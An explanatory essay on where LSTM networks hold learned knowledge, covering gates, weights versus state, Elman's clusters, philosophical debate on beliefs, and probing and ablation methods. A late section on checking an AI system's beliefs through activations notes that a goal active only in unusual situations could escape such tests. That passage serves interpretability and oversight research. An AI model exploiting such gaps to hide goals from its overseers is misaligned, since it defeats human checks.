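# Where LSTM networks hold what they have learned: weights, hidden states and concepts

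## What is an LSTM, and what does it carry from one step to the next?

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a kind of recurrent neural network. It reads a sequence, such as the letters of a text or the samples of a sound recording, one item at a time. After each item, it passes a list of numbers to the next step. The design dates from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997), and in the 2010s it became a common choice for speech recognition, machine translation and text prediction.

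An LSTM network computes with two sets of numbers, its weights and its state. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The state starts afresh with each new sequence, normally at zero, and changes at every step. Researchers who want to find where a trained network holds some property of its input, such as that a bracket is still open or that the subject of a sentence is plural, can therefore look in either the weights or the state, and they need to know how the two interact. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called the activations of a recurrent network its short-term memory and the slowly changing weights its long-term memory. They designed the LSTM to make the short-term memory last, hence the name "long short-term memory".

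### One rule, applied at every step

*A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) boils a recurrent network down to two functions:

$$s_t = R(s_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = O(s_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the item at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state after the network has read it, and $y_t$ is the output. The weights are inside $R$ and $O$ and are the same at every step. After three steps, $s_3 = R(R(R(s_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)$, so the state depends on all three items. The network has no other access to earlier items, so a letter from ten steps back can affect the next output only if the state still holds some information about it.

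The network has to be trained to make the trace useful, and the most common training task is to predict the next item. *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a page in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the word "machine" as its example. The network reads m, a, c, h, i, n, and the correct answers are a, c, h, i, n, e. At each step the output layer gives every character in the alphabet a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss at that step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct character, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

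The training text has no labels for brackets or plural subjects. If the network learns to track them, it is because doing so makes the next character easier to predict. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* mentions that character-level recurrent networks generate text with plausible line lengths and balanced nested parentheses, unlike models that use only the last few characters.

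To improve the weights, training needs the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The standard way to compute it is backpropagation through time. This method lays out a copy of $R$ for every step, making a very deep ordinary network whose layers share the same weights, and then applies the chain rule backwards from the losses to the weights. This takes a lot of computation for long texts, so practitioners cut the text into chunks. The state at the end of one chunk becomes the starting state of the next, but the gradient stops at the boundary. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, used chunks of 100 characters.

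### Why gradients vanish

In the simplest recurrent network, each unit (one coordinate of the state) takes a weighted sum of the input and the previous state and squashes the result into a fixed range. This recomputes the whole state at every step. With the right weights, such a network could in principle hold a fact for a long time, but those weights are very hard to find through training.

If the item at step 1 matters for the prediction at step 101, training requires calculating how the loss at step 101 would respond to a small change in the state at step 1. For a single unit that feeds back into itself, the chain rule gives the answer as a product of 100 factors, one for each step. Each factor is the unit's weight on itself times the slope of the squashing function. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber point out that the slope of the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, is never more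 than 0.25, so any weight smaller than 4 in absolute value gives a factor below 1. With a weight of 2, the factor is at most 0.5, so at most a thousandth of the signal is left after 10 steps, and less than one part in $10^{30}$ after 100. A full network adds up such products over many routes, but the sum still shrinks exponentially if all the weights are small enough.

If the factors are above 1, the product explodes instead. This problem is easier to fix. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed scaling the gradient down whenever its norm passes a limit. Scaling does not help with a vanished gradient, because the contribution of distant items is by then tiny compared with that of recent ones.

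### From a constant loop to gates

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber worked out what a unit needs for each factor in the product to equal exactly 1. The unit must be linear, with no squashing in its loop, and its weight on itself must be 1. It then copies its value from step to step, and the error signal travels back along the same loop without shrinking. They called this the constant error carousel.

On its own, the carousel creates conflicting demands on its incoming and outgoing weights. The same incoming weight has to let a relevant item in and later keep irrelevant items from disturbing the stored value. The same outgoing weight has to make that value available when other units need it and keep it from interfering with them when they don't. Fixed weights cannot do both, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step.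 An input gate controls what is written to the carousel, and an output gate controls when the stored value is read.

They tested the idea on a task with only two sequences. One begins and ends with x, the other begins and ends with y, and the symbols in between are the same, so the network can predict the last symbol only if it still holds the first. With a delay of 100 steps, a conventional network trained by backpropagation through time never succeeded within five million training sequences. The LSTM succeeded in every trial, after about 5,000 sequences on average. The task was built to expose the conventional network's weakness, and on natural data the LSTM's advantage varies. In *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) found that plain and gated networks performed similarly on polyphonic music, but gated networks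 did much better on raw speech. On one speech dataset, the average test loss was 6.44 for the plain network and 2.70 for the LSTM.

The 1997 LSTM unit could not reset itself. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reset all activations after each training sequence, which works as long as someone marks where sequences end. *Learning to Forget* (Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins, 2000) showed that on a continuous stream the stored values may grow without limit until the network breaks down. The paper added a forget gate, which lets a unit learn to reset itself. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) notes that fixing this gate at 1 for all steps gives the simpler LSTM without a forget gate.

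### The equations

An LSTM layer with $n$ units carries two vectors of $n$ numbers each: the cell state $c$, which is the protected memory, and the hidden state $h$, which is what the layer shows to everything else. At each step it computes

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
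$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are the weights. The vectors $b$ are also called biases, and they set a gate's value when its other inputs are zero. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, tanh is a similar curve from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors unit by unit.

The candidate $g$ is the new content that a unit might store, a value between −1 and 1. The input gate $i$ sets how much of the candidate is added. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The new cell state is the sum of these two parts. The output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell state, after squashing, appears in $h$.

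All four quantities depend on the previous hidden state of every unit in the layer, so units influence each other through $h$, but not directly through $c$. While its output gate is shut, a unit can therefore hold a value for many steps without affecting anything else in the network. The values in $h$ always lie between −1 and 1, whereas those in $c$ can grow by up to 1 per step and have no upper limit.

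*LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) takes as standard a variant with "peephole" connections, which let a unit's own gates read its cell state directly. These connections give the cell state a second way to influence what happens next, though only through the gates of the same unit. Greff and colleagues trained this design and eight versions with a single change each on speech, handwriting and music, 5,400 runs in all. No version did significantly better than the standard one, and the forget gate and the tanh before the output gate were the most critical components.

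The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced as a simpler alternative, has no separate cell state and carries only $h$, which it updates by

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t, \qquad \tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$$

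where the update gate $z$ mixes old and new content and the reset gate $r$ sets how much of the old state enters the new candidate, each gate being a sigmoid of $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ as in the LSTM. This is the notation of Chung and colleagues; Cho and colleagues have $z$ and $1-z$ the other way round, so a gate value near 1 in their paper means "keep".

### An open bracket, by hand

Karpathy and colleagues remark that it is a simple exercise to write down weights for a unit that tracks whether the text is inside a quotation. A bracket works the same way. Let one unit have the following gate values:

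| Input | f | i | g | o | c afterwards | h afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 100 letters, slow fading | 0.999 | 0 | any | 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 100 letters, faster fading | 0.99 | 0 | any | 1 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| ")" | 0 | 0 | any | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On "(", the forget gate erases the old value and the input gate adds the candidate, so $c = 0 \cdot c + 1 \cdot 1 = 1$. The output gate is open, so $h = \tanh(1) = 0.76$. On each letter, the input gate adds nothing and the old value shrinks a little. After 100 letters, the cell state is $0.99^{100} = 0.37$ with $f = 0.99$, and 0.90 with $f = 0.999$. The two middle rows show alternative settings of the same unit. On ")", the forget gate erases the value and the input gate adds nothing, so the cell state returns to 0.

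The rest of the network can use $h$. Suppose the output layer has a weight of 3 from this unit to the score for ")". Just after an opening bracket, the unit adds 2.3 to that score, which makes the odds of ")" about ten times what they would be if the unit were at zero. After 100 letters, the odds are nearly nine times as high with slow fading, but only about three times with faster fading.

Only $c$ and $h$ in the table belong to the state. The network computes $f$, $i$, $g$ and $o$ at each step from the weights, the current character and the previous $h$, and discards them once it has the new state. The weights are not in the table. For the forget gate, they could be a bias of 4.6, since $\sigma(4.6) = 0.99$, and an input weight of −9.2 for each of the two brackets, which brings the gate down to 0.01 when a bracket arrives. With a bias of 6.9 and input weights of −11.5, a bracket would still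 clear the unit, but the gate would be 0.999 on letters, so the value would fade more slowly. The value 0.37 in the state records that a bracket opened in this text and has not closed. The weights determine that "(" switches the unit on, that ")" clears it, and how fast it fades in between, and they are the same for every text the network reads.

The forget gate also explains why such a unit can be learned. Along the direct path through the cell state, the gradient over 100 letters is the product of the 100 forget-gate values, which is again 0.37 or 0.90, compared with less than $10^{-30}$ for the plain unit above.

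The toy unit cannot handle nesting. After "((" and a single ")", it reads zero although one bracket is still open. Different weights fix this. If $f$ stays at 1, the input gate opens on both brackets, and the candidate is 1 for "(" and −1 for ")", then $c$ counts the depth. Higher counts are harder to tell apart in the hidden state, since tanh(2) is 0.96 and tanh(3) is 0.995.

A sigmoid also never quite reaches 0 or 1, so real gates can only approach the values in the table. Karpathy and colleagues measured how close they get, counting a gate as saturated below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the upper layers of their trained LSTMs, many gates were saturated nearly all the time, and some forget gates stayed above 0.9 almost constantly. Gate values in the first layer were much more spread out, and Karpathy and colleagues say they struggle to explain why. The hand-made weights prove only that an LSTM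 can contain units like the bracket unit, so finding out whether training produces them requires examining trained networks.

### Layers, and what to call things

Most LSTMs in use have more than one layer. Each layer above the first takes the hidden state of the layer below at step $t$ as its input $x_t$, and the output layer takes the hidden state of the top one. Every layer has its own weights, its own $h$ and its own $c$. Dive into Deep Learning's *Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* notes that a single-layer network is already deep across time steps, because an early input passes through the layer once per step. Stacking layers adds depth within a step. Using about the same total number of weights, Karpathy and colleagues got a test loss of 1.161 on *War and Peace* from their largest one-layer LSTM, 1.092 from two layers and 1.082 from three. On the Linux source code, adding the third layer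 did not improve the loss.

The network therefore carries $h$ and $c$ for all layers from one step to the next. These are far fewer numbers than the weights. The largest one-layer LSTM of Karpathy and colleagues had 512 units and about 1.3 million weights, and it carried 1,024 numbers.

A hidden layer is any layer between the network's input and output, including its weights and, in an LSTM, its gates. A hidden state is a vector of values that such a layer produces at one time step. Dive into Deep Learning warns readers not to confuse the two. Readers of the older literature have reason to be careful, because Hochreiter and Schmidhuber include both the memory cells and the gate units in the hidden layer.

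The names for the two vectors differ too:

| Work | Name for $c$ | Name for $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hochreiter and Schmidhuber | internal state | memory cell output |
| Chung and colleagues | memory cell | activation, or output |
| Greff and colleagues | cell | block output |
| Karpathy and colleagues | memory vector | hidden state vector |

Greff and colleagues add to the confusion by using the letter $h$ for the squashing function in front of the output gate. In work on plain recurrent networks and GRUs, "hidden state" means everything the network carries from one step to the next, because these networks carry only one vector.

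It is clearest to use *hidden state* only for $h$, *cell state* only for $c$, and *state* without an adjective for both, across all layers. A *unit* is one coordinate of a layer, with one entry in $h$ and one in $c$. Many papers call a unit a neuron or a cell, and when they report what a "cell" does, readers have to check which of the two entries was recorded. For instance, Karpathy and colleagues illustrate their cells with text coloured by $\tanh(c)$, which is the stored value before the output gate has acted on it. Much less of that value may have reached the other units.

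## Is learned knowledge in the weights or in the hidden state?

When an LSTM that has learned to predict English text is halfway through a sentence with an open bracket, saying that it "knows" about brackets could mean two things. It could mean that the network has learned how brackets work in general, so that an opening one makes a closing one more likely, or that it has registered the open bracket in this particular sentence.

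Resetting the state separates *lasting knowledge*, which survives the reset, from *current information*, which does not. If we set $h$ and $c$ to zero in every layer and give the network a new text, it closes brackets as well as it did before. What it learned about brackets in general must therefore be in the weights, since the reset left only them in place. But an open bracket in the old sentence no longer raises the probability of ")", because that information was in the state.

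The weights are a far larger store than the hidden state. The 512-unit LSTM that Karpathy and colleagues trained on *War and Peace* has more than 1,200 weights for each number in its state. Nearly all of these weights belong to the three gates and the candidate, which need 4 × 512 = 2,048 weighted sums. Each sum has 512 weights for the previous hidden state, 87 for the different characters that appear in the book, and a bias.

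Even so, the weights are compact compared with a plain record of the training text. Karpathy and colleagues also built a 20-gram model, which predicts the next character from stored statistics about short character sequences. It took up 3 gigabytes, while their largest recurrent networks took up 11 megabytes, and the best of these networks predicted *War and Peace* better (a test loss of 1.077 against 1.195). One can look up and delete the 20-gram model's entry for a given sequence, but the weights of an LSTM have no such entries. Much of the philosophical argument about what these networks know starts from this difference.

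### The bottleneck argument

Anything the network has picked up from the current text must be in the state. This follows from the form of the update rule alone, $s_{t+1} = R(s_t, x_{t+1})$, where $s$ is the whole state.

1. After step $t$, the network computes its next state from $s_t$ and the next item alone.
2. The same holds at each later step, so the output $k$ steps later depends only on $s_t$ and the items read since: $y_{t+k} = F_k(s_t, x_{t+1}, \dots, x_{t+k})$.
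3. Suppose two different histories, A and B, leave exactly the same $s_t$. If the same items follow, $F_k$ receives the same arguments in both cases, so all later outputs are the same.
4. Therefore, if any continuation leads to different outputs after A and after B, the two histories must have left different states.

Suppose text A contains an opening bracket where text B has a comma, and the same 100 letters follow in both. If the network then gives ")" a higher probability after A than after B, we can conclude from its outputs alone that its state just before that prediction differs between the two texts.

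The argument holds only if the state includes both $h$ and $c$ in every layer. When the output gate of the hand-made bracket unit is shut, only $c$ differs between an open and a closed bracket, so a researcher who records only $h$ could miss the difference until the gate opens.

The argument shows only that the states differ in some way. The difference need not be simple, and could consist of tiny changes in hundreds of units, which later weights amplify. It also need not match a human concept. The network might respond to some mixture of brackets, line length and recent punctuation that happens to predict ")" well.

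The converse also fails, because different histories can leave different hidden states even when the difference doesn't affect what comes next. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained small recurrent networks on strings from an artificial grammar. The grammar is a diagram of nodes joined by lettered arrows, and a legal string spells out a path along the arrows. Which letters may follow depends only on the current node, so ideal prediction doesn't require any information about the path to that node. The trained network's hidden states did group by node. Within the group for one node, however, states after strings ending in VV, PS, XS and SXS formed separate subgroups, so the hidden states still contained some of this unneeded information about the path.

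Some lasting knowledge also does not show up in the state at all. While the bracket unit processes a page without brackets, its $c$ and $h$ stay at zero. A second unit with no sensitivity to brackets could go through exactly the same values. The two would respond differently to a bracket, and that difference is only in the weights. So failing to find a concept in the state while a network processes some text is not good evidence that the network lacks the concept, because the text may not have activated it.

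The meaning of a hidden state also depends on the weights. A value of 0.37 in the bracket unit represents an open bracket only in combination with that network's weights. In another network, the same value could represent something else or nothing at all.

### Word classes in Elman's network

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) is the best-known early search for learned categories in a recurrent network's state. Elman's network was simpler than an LSTM, with one layer of 150 hidden units and no gates or cell state. At each step, it received the next word and its own previous hidden state.

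Elman generated 10,000 two- and three-word sentences, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words and joined them into a stream of 27,354 words. Each word had its own input unit, so the input encoding made "boy" no more similar to "girl" than to "smash". Elman trained the network to predict the next word. It could not do this with certainty, so he compared its outputs with how often each word followed in the same context. After six passes through the stream, the average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

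He then froze the weights, ran the stream through the network once more and saved the hidden state after each word. For each of the 29 words, he averaged the states that followed it. He then applied hierarchical clustering to the averages, a method that joins the most similar vectors first, then the most similar groups, until they form a single tree. The tree's main split was between nouns and verbs. Verbs were divided by whether they took an object always, sometimes or never. Nouns were divided into animate and inanimate, and below that into humans, animals, food and breakable things.

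Averaging alone could have produced some of this. Elman reports Tony Plate's observation that words of the same class follow similar words, and that the hidden state depends heavily on what came before. The averages for two nouns would then be alike even in an untrained network. Elman therefore also clustered all the individual states. No occurrence of a word fell in another word's branch, and the tree above the level of single words matched the one built from averages. Within a word's branch, occurrences at the start of a sentence were mostly grouped separately from those at the end. Elman described nouns as occupying one region of the space of hidden states and verbs another, with smaller regions inside for single words and their contexts.

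The hidden state contains word classes only as current information. After "boy", for example, it indicates that a noun of a certain kind has just arrived in a certain context. The knowledge that "boy" is a noun is in the weights, since the network still handles the word as a noun after the state is reset. Each word has its own input unit, so the only weights specific to "boy" as an input are the 150 that run from that unit to the hidden units. (Another 150 run from the hidden units to the output unit for "boy" and help to determine when the network predicts the word.) If the network responds to "boy" much as it does to "girl", the two words must have similar effects through their input weights, in combination with the weights that all words share.

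Context can also do some of this without word-specific learning. Elman made up a word, "zog", with an input pattern new to the network, substituted it for "man" everywhere, and ran 10,000 new sentences through the frozen network. In the new tree, "zog" appeared where "man" had been. This shows that current information can place an unknown word, but I would give it less weight than the main result. Plate's objection applies fully to "zog", because it occurred in exactly the contexts of "man", and Elman reports the check on individual states only for the original words.

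Elman also qualified his claims about the categories. The network had only word order to learn from, and nothing connected "cookie" to anything edible. McClelland compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio. "Food" is the researcher's label for a cluster of words that occur in similar positions.

### Do the weights contain beliefs?

Elman's paper appeared during a dispute about connectionism, the approach that models the mind with networks of simple units. Many connectionists held that a network's knowledge is in its connections. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) quotes Paul Smolensky as writing that "these weights are usually regarded as encoding the system's knowledge". He compared the weights to the program of an ordinary computer. The case for this view is strong, because the weights are the only lasting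 thing that training changes. Replacing them may change everything the network does, whereas wiping the hidden state removes only what it held about the text being processed.

Ramsey and colleagues accepted this picture for the sake of argument and drew a radical conclusion from it. In everyday psychology, they argue, beliefs have three features, which they call propositional modularity. First, a person can gain or lose a single belief, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Second, each belief has a content. Third, a particular belief can cause a particular inference or action. If Inspector Clouseau believes both that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs, either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume that there is a fact about which one did.

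To show that a network need not work like this, they trained a small one, Network A, to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur". It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, whose value had to be above 0.9 for true propositions and below 0.1 for false ones. The trained network judged all 16 correctly, but no single part of it stores "Dogs have fur". Nearly every weight contributes to many of the answers, so they think it makes no sense to ask whether the stored belief about dogs' fur caused a given output. They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus one more. In a traditional model of memory, this would add one entry, but Network B's weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no part of the difference corresponded to the added proposition.

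The comparison also casts doubt on the idea that believing something is a natural kind of state. Networks A and B both classify "dogs have fur" as true, as would countless others with slightly different training sets, yet Ramsey and colleagues find nothing these networks have in common when described in terms of weights and units. They argue that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs in the everyday sense, but they take no position on whether it does.

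*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls their argument the most widely debated one from connectionism to eliminativism, the view that beliefs and desires do not exist. Eliminativism is older than this argument. *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (Churchland, 1981) describes it as the thesis that our common-sense conception of the mind is a radically false theory. An eliminativist can still think that networks have concepts, because a region for nouns, such as Elman's, is quite different from a stored sentence with a truth value. Churchland's own later work describes concepts in terms of typical patterns of activation, which fits well with Elman's regions.

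The argument seems to me fairly convincing about an LSTM's weights and much less so about its state. Network A takes each proposition separately and carries nothing forward, so it has only the lasting knowledge that training spreads over many weights. Ramsey and colleagues discuss the objection that we can tell Henry where the keys are, while their network would need extensive retraining to learn one more proposition. An LSTM can register a new fact in its state by reading it, without any change to its weights, although it loses the fact at the next reset. Experiments can test whether it registers the fact separately, so that one could remove it and leave everything else alone.

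Activations can have structure even when the weights that produce them show no visible structure. Elman's input weights would have looked unpromising to anyone who read them one by one, and he found the tree only when he compared whole hidden states. Network A had also done more than memorize its training sentences. It correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

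Nicholas Shea's theory of representation gives conditions under which such activation patterns have content. Harding (2023) summarises the theory in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. On this account, a component represents a property if it carries information about the property by correlating with it, and if this information helps explain how the system performs a task that selection or learning has shaped it to perform. The theory does not require a separate symbol or a sentence-like belief. One of Elman's clusters could qualify, because it correlates with word class. Word class matters for predicting the next word, which is the task the network was trained to perform. But clustering alone does not show whether the network's predictions depend on the differences between the clusters.

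### Three conditions for a representation

In machine learning, people often call any vector of activations a "representation". Harding uses the word more strictly and proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

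She presents them as building blocks that theories may combine in different ways, rather than as a strict definition. Her scheme divides a system into an upstream part, which turns an input into an activation, and a downstream part, which turns the activation into an output. One can divide an LSTM this way at any step $t$. Everything up to $t$ is upstream, the state is the activation, and the rest of the run is downstream.

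**Information.** Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses these examples to explain why philosophers should care about probes. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations. The simplest kind computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $p$ is the probability that, for instance, a bracket is open. The researcher runs the frozen network on many texts, saves $h$ at each step, labels each step as "open" or "closed", and fits $w$ and $b$ to part of the data. If the probe then does well on texts left out of the fitting, the hidden state carries the information in a form that this kind of probe can extract.

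That is compatible with the network making no use of it. Add a second unit to the toy network that copies the bracket unit's every value, but set all the weights leading out of it to zero. A probe can read open brackets from the copy perfectly, and yet the copy has no effect on anything. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, have a more picturesque example. If you throw block letters into a pond, someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not thereby represent the word. (What else can go wrong with probes is a matter for the section on reading the whole hidden state.)

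The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts as directions in the space of activations. Researchers often discuss it without saying whether they mean that a feature has become decodable from the activations or that the later computation uses it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asks them to state which claim they are making.

To test whether the network uses information in its hidden state, researchers change the state and observe the effect on the output. The crudest way is *ablation*, which sets a unit or group of units to a fixed value, often zero, so that it can no longer vary with the input. Ablating the real bracket unit just after an opening bracket removes its tenfold boost to the odds of ")", while ablating the idle copy changes nothing.

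The effect of ablation in an LSTM depends on which of the two vectors one ablates, and for how long. For example, 100 letters after the bracket, the bracket unit has $c = 0.37$ and $h = 0.35$. Setting $h$ to zero for one step hides the value from the output and from the other units at that step. But the cell state still holds 0.37, so $h$ returns to about 0.35 at the next letter. To erase the memory, one has to set $c$ to zero or hold $h$ at zero at every step from then on.

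Zero also has a meaning in this unit. It is the value the unit would have if no bracket were open, so the ablation in effect replaces "open" with "closed". In another unit, zero might never occur in normal running, and the network may then misbehave only because the value is abnormal for that unit. Researchers sometimes use a unit's average value instead, but this does not fully solve the problem, since the average can be unusual too.

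Ablating single units works poorly when a concept is spread over many of them, as Millière and Buckner point out, because each unit may take part in several concepts at once. An alternative is to remove one direction from the hidden state. If a probe reads a property along the direction $w$, then

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

removes whatever $h$ has along $w$. With $w = (1, 1)$ and $h = (0.6, 0.2)$, the result is $(0.2, -0.2)$. The sum that the probe relied on is now zero, while the difference between the two units is still 0.4. Since another probe might find the same property along a different direction, the method known as iterative nullspace projection trains a new probe on the altered activations, removes its direction as well, and repeats this until little that a linear probe can detect is left. If the network's performance on the task then falls, that is evidence that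 it was using the information.

*Intervention* is the broader term for changing the state while the network runs to test whether its behaviour changes as predicted. A good intervention tests a more specific prediction than "performance gets worse". In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on one input and saves its activations, then runs it on a second input and replaces some of the activations with the saved ones. To test the bracket unit, we could save its cell state after a text with an open bracket and insert it while the network processes a text without an open bracket. If the unit works as we think, the probability of ")" should go up and little else should change.

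The bottleneck argument limits what patching can show. If we replace the entire state with the state from another text, the network must continue exactly as if it had read that text, however it is organised internally, so a successful patch tells us nothing about that organisation. Patches become informative when they are small, so that most of the state still comes from the original text.

Even a small, reliable effect from changing part of a network doesn't show what that part does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. The distinction is easy to see in an LSTM, because each unit's gates depend on the hidden state of the whole layer. A unit might carry no information about brackets but help keep the bracket unit's forget gate open. Ablating it would make the network forget open brackets,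 and a researcher who looked only at the loss of performance might conclude that the unit stores them. A probe would find no bracket information in the unit, which is a good reason to test both what information a unit carries and how the network uses it.

An ablation can also understate a component's role, so a small effect does not establish that the intact system made no use of it. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which later components partly compensated for ablated ones, to a degree that varied with the input. They compare this to zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing at once, but singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

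**Misrepresentation.** A belief or a map can be wrong, and we often want to explain a network's mistakes by saying that it got something wrong about its input. On some accounts, though, only a true signal counts as information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, nothing can carry the information that there is a fire unless there is one. Harding gives an example of such a mistake, in which a language model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher may suspect that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, one would check whether a probe for parts of speech classifies the word as a verb, then change the activations so that the probe classifies it as a noun, changing as little else as possible. If the model now accepts the sentence, that supports the explanation.

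The toy bracket unit is a harder case. After "((" and one ")", its activation is zero although a bracket is still open. If the unit represents "a bracket is open", the zero is an error. But one could equally say that it represents "there has been an opening bracket since the last closing one", and then it is always right. Its activations are the same on both readings, so a probe cannot show which is correct. The task gives some reason to call the zero an error, because training rewards good predictions of ")", and for these it matters more whether a bracket is open than which kind of bracket came last. I doubt this would persuade someone who prefers the other reading.

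*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out this third condition, misrepresentation, though its information condition is nearly the same as Harding's and its conditions on use are closely related. It argues that neither representing nor misrepresenting something explains behaviour on its own, so a test for representation should not require the possibility of error. It also objects that Harding ties a representation to one task, which makes it harder to say that the same pattern represents the same thing across tasks. For the bracket unit, I think Harding's view is stronger on this last point, because without a task it is hard to say what the unit is getting right or wrong.

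### Why checks on an AI system's beliefs look at activations

The same distinctions matter to people who want to know what an AI system treats as true, or what it is aiming at, without relying on what it writes. They mostly search its activations, partly because activations vary with the input. A researcher can label inputs by whether a statement is true or a bracket is open, then use a probe to find activations that correlate with the labels. This doesn't work with the weights of a single network, because they are the same for every input. The activations are also where the network applies its lasting knowledge to a particular input. Changing them affects only one run, whereas changing the weights may affect everything the network does.

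We can label sentences as true or false, but if a system assigns values to outcomes, we do not know in advance what those values are, so we cannot label them. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Kaarel Hänni proposes searching for such unlabeled concepts using the relations they should satisfy. The proposal is modeled on a method by Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt (2022), which searches a language model's activations for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. They found one that correlated fairly well with whether the statements were true. Hänni suggests searching for preferences in the same way, using a feature that obeys the axioms of rational choice between gambles.

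The relations may fit too many things. Hänni points out that ranking gambles by the expected value of any quantity satisfies those axioms. A search for a system's preferences could therefore return its estimate of how much money is at stake. The post was a framework for experiments, most of which nobody had yet run.

Beliefs need stricter tests than grammatical features do. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria. Accuracy and use closely match two of Harding's conditions. Coherence means roughly that the beliefs fit together logically, and uniformity means that the system encodes truth in the same way across subjects. Neither has a counterpart for a property such as grammatical number.

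A system that passed all these tests could still have goals or beliefs that the tests missed. A goal that becomes active only in an unusual situation may leave no trace in the activations until then, just as the bracket unit may leave none on a page without brackets. Searching activations can only cover the inputs that someone thought to try.

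## Can a single unit represent a concept?

Training might never produce anything like the hand-made bracket unit. It could spread every fact over hundreds of units, and because it cuts the gradient at the edge of each chunk, the network might not learn to remember anything for longer than a chunk. Karpathy and colleagues raised this doubt and looked for interpretable units in their best networks trained on *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel source code.

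### Quotes, line lengths and indentation

"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" coloured passages of text by the stored value of a single unit and found one unit that counted line length. Its value was high at the start of a line and fell a little with each character until the next line break. The *War and Peace* file had a line break about every 70 characters, so this counter helps to predict the next one. Other units switched on inside quotations, inside strings and comments in code, or in the parentheses after an "if". Another unit's value rose as the indentation of the code deepened.

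The quote unit kept its value through a quotation of about 230 characters, although the gradient never reached back more than 100 characters during training. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such units first develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible because the weights are the same at every step. If they preserve the value from character 50 of a quotation to character 51, they will probably also preserve it from character 200 to 201.

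A forget gate has to stay at about 0.997 to keep half of a stored value over 230 characters if the unit doesn't rewrite it. Karpathy and colleagues call units whose forget gates are almost always above 0.9 "nearly perfect integrators", meaning that they add up what comes in and lose almost nothing. But a gate that stays at 0.9 leaves only about $3 \times 10^{-11}$ of the value after 230 characters. Either the quote unit's forget gate stays much closer to 1, or the unit keeps renewing its value through the input gate. The published gate statistics fit both explanations.

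There is separate evidence that the network as a whole keeps track of open brackets. Karpathy and colleagues grouped the closing braces in the Linux code by their distance from the matching opening brace, and compared the LSTM's predictions with those of the 20-gram model. At distances up to 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better. Its advantage grew up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. The 20-gram model has no access to braces further back than 20 characters, so the LSTM must have carried this information in its state. Karpathy and colleagues did not ablate any of the units shown in the coloured passages, so it is unclear whether the LSTM relied on them.

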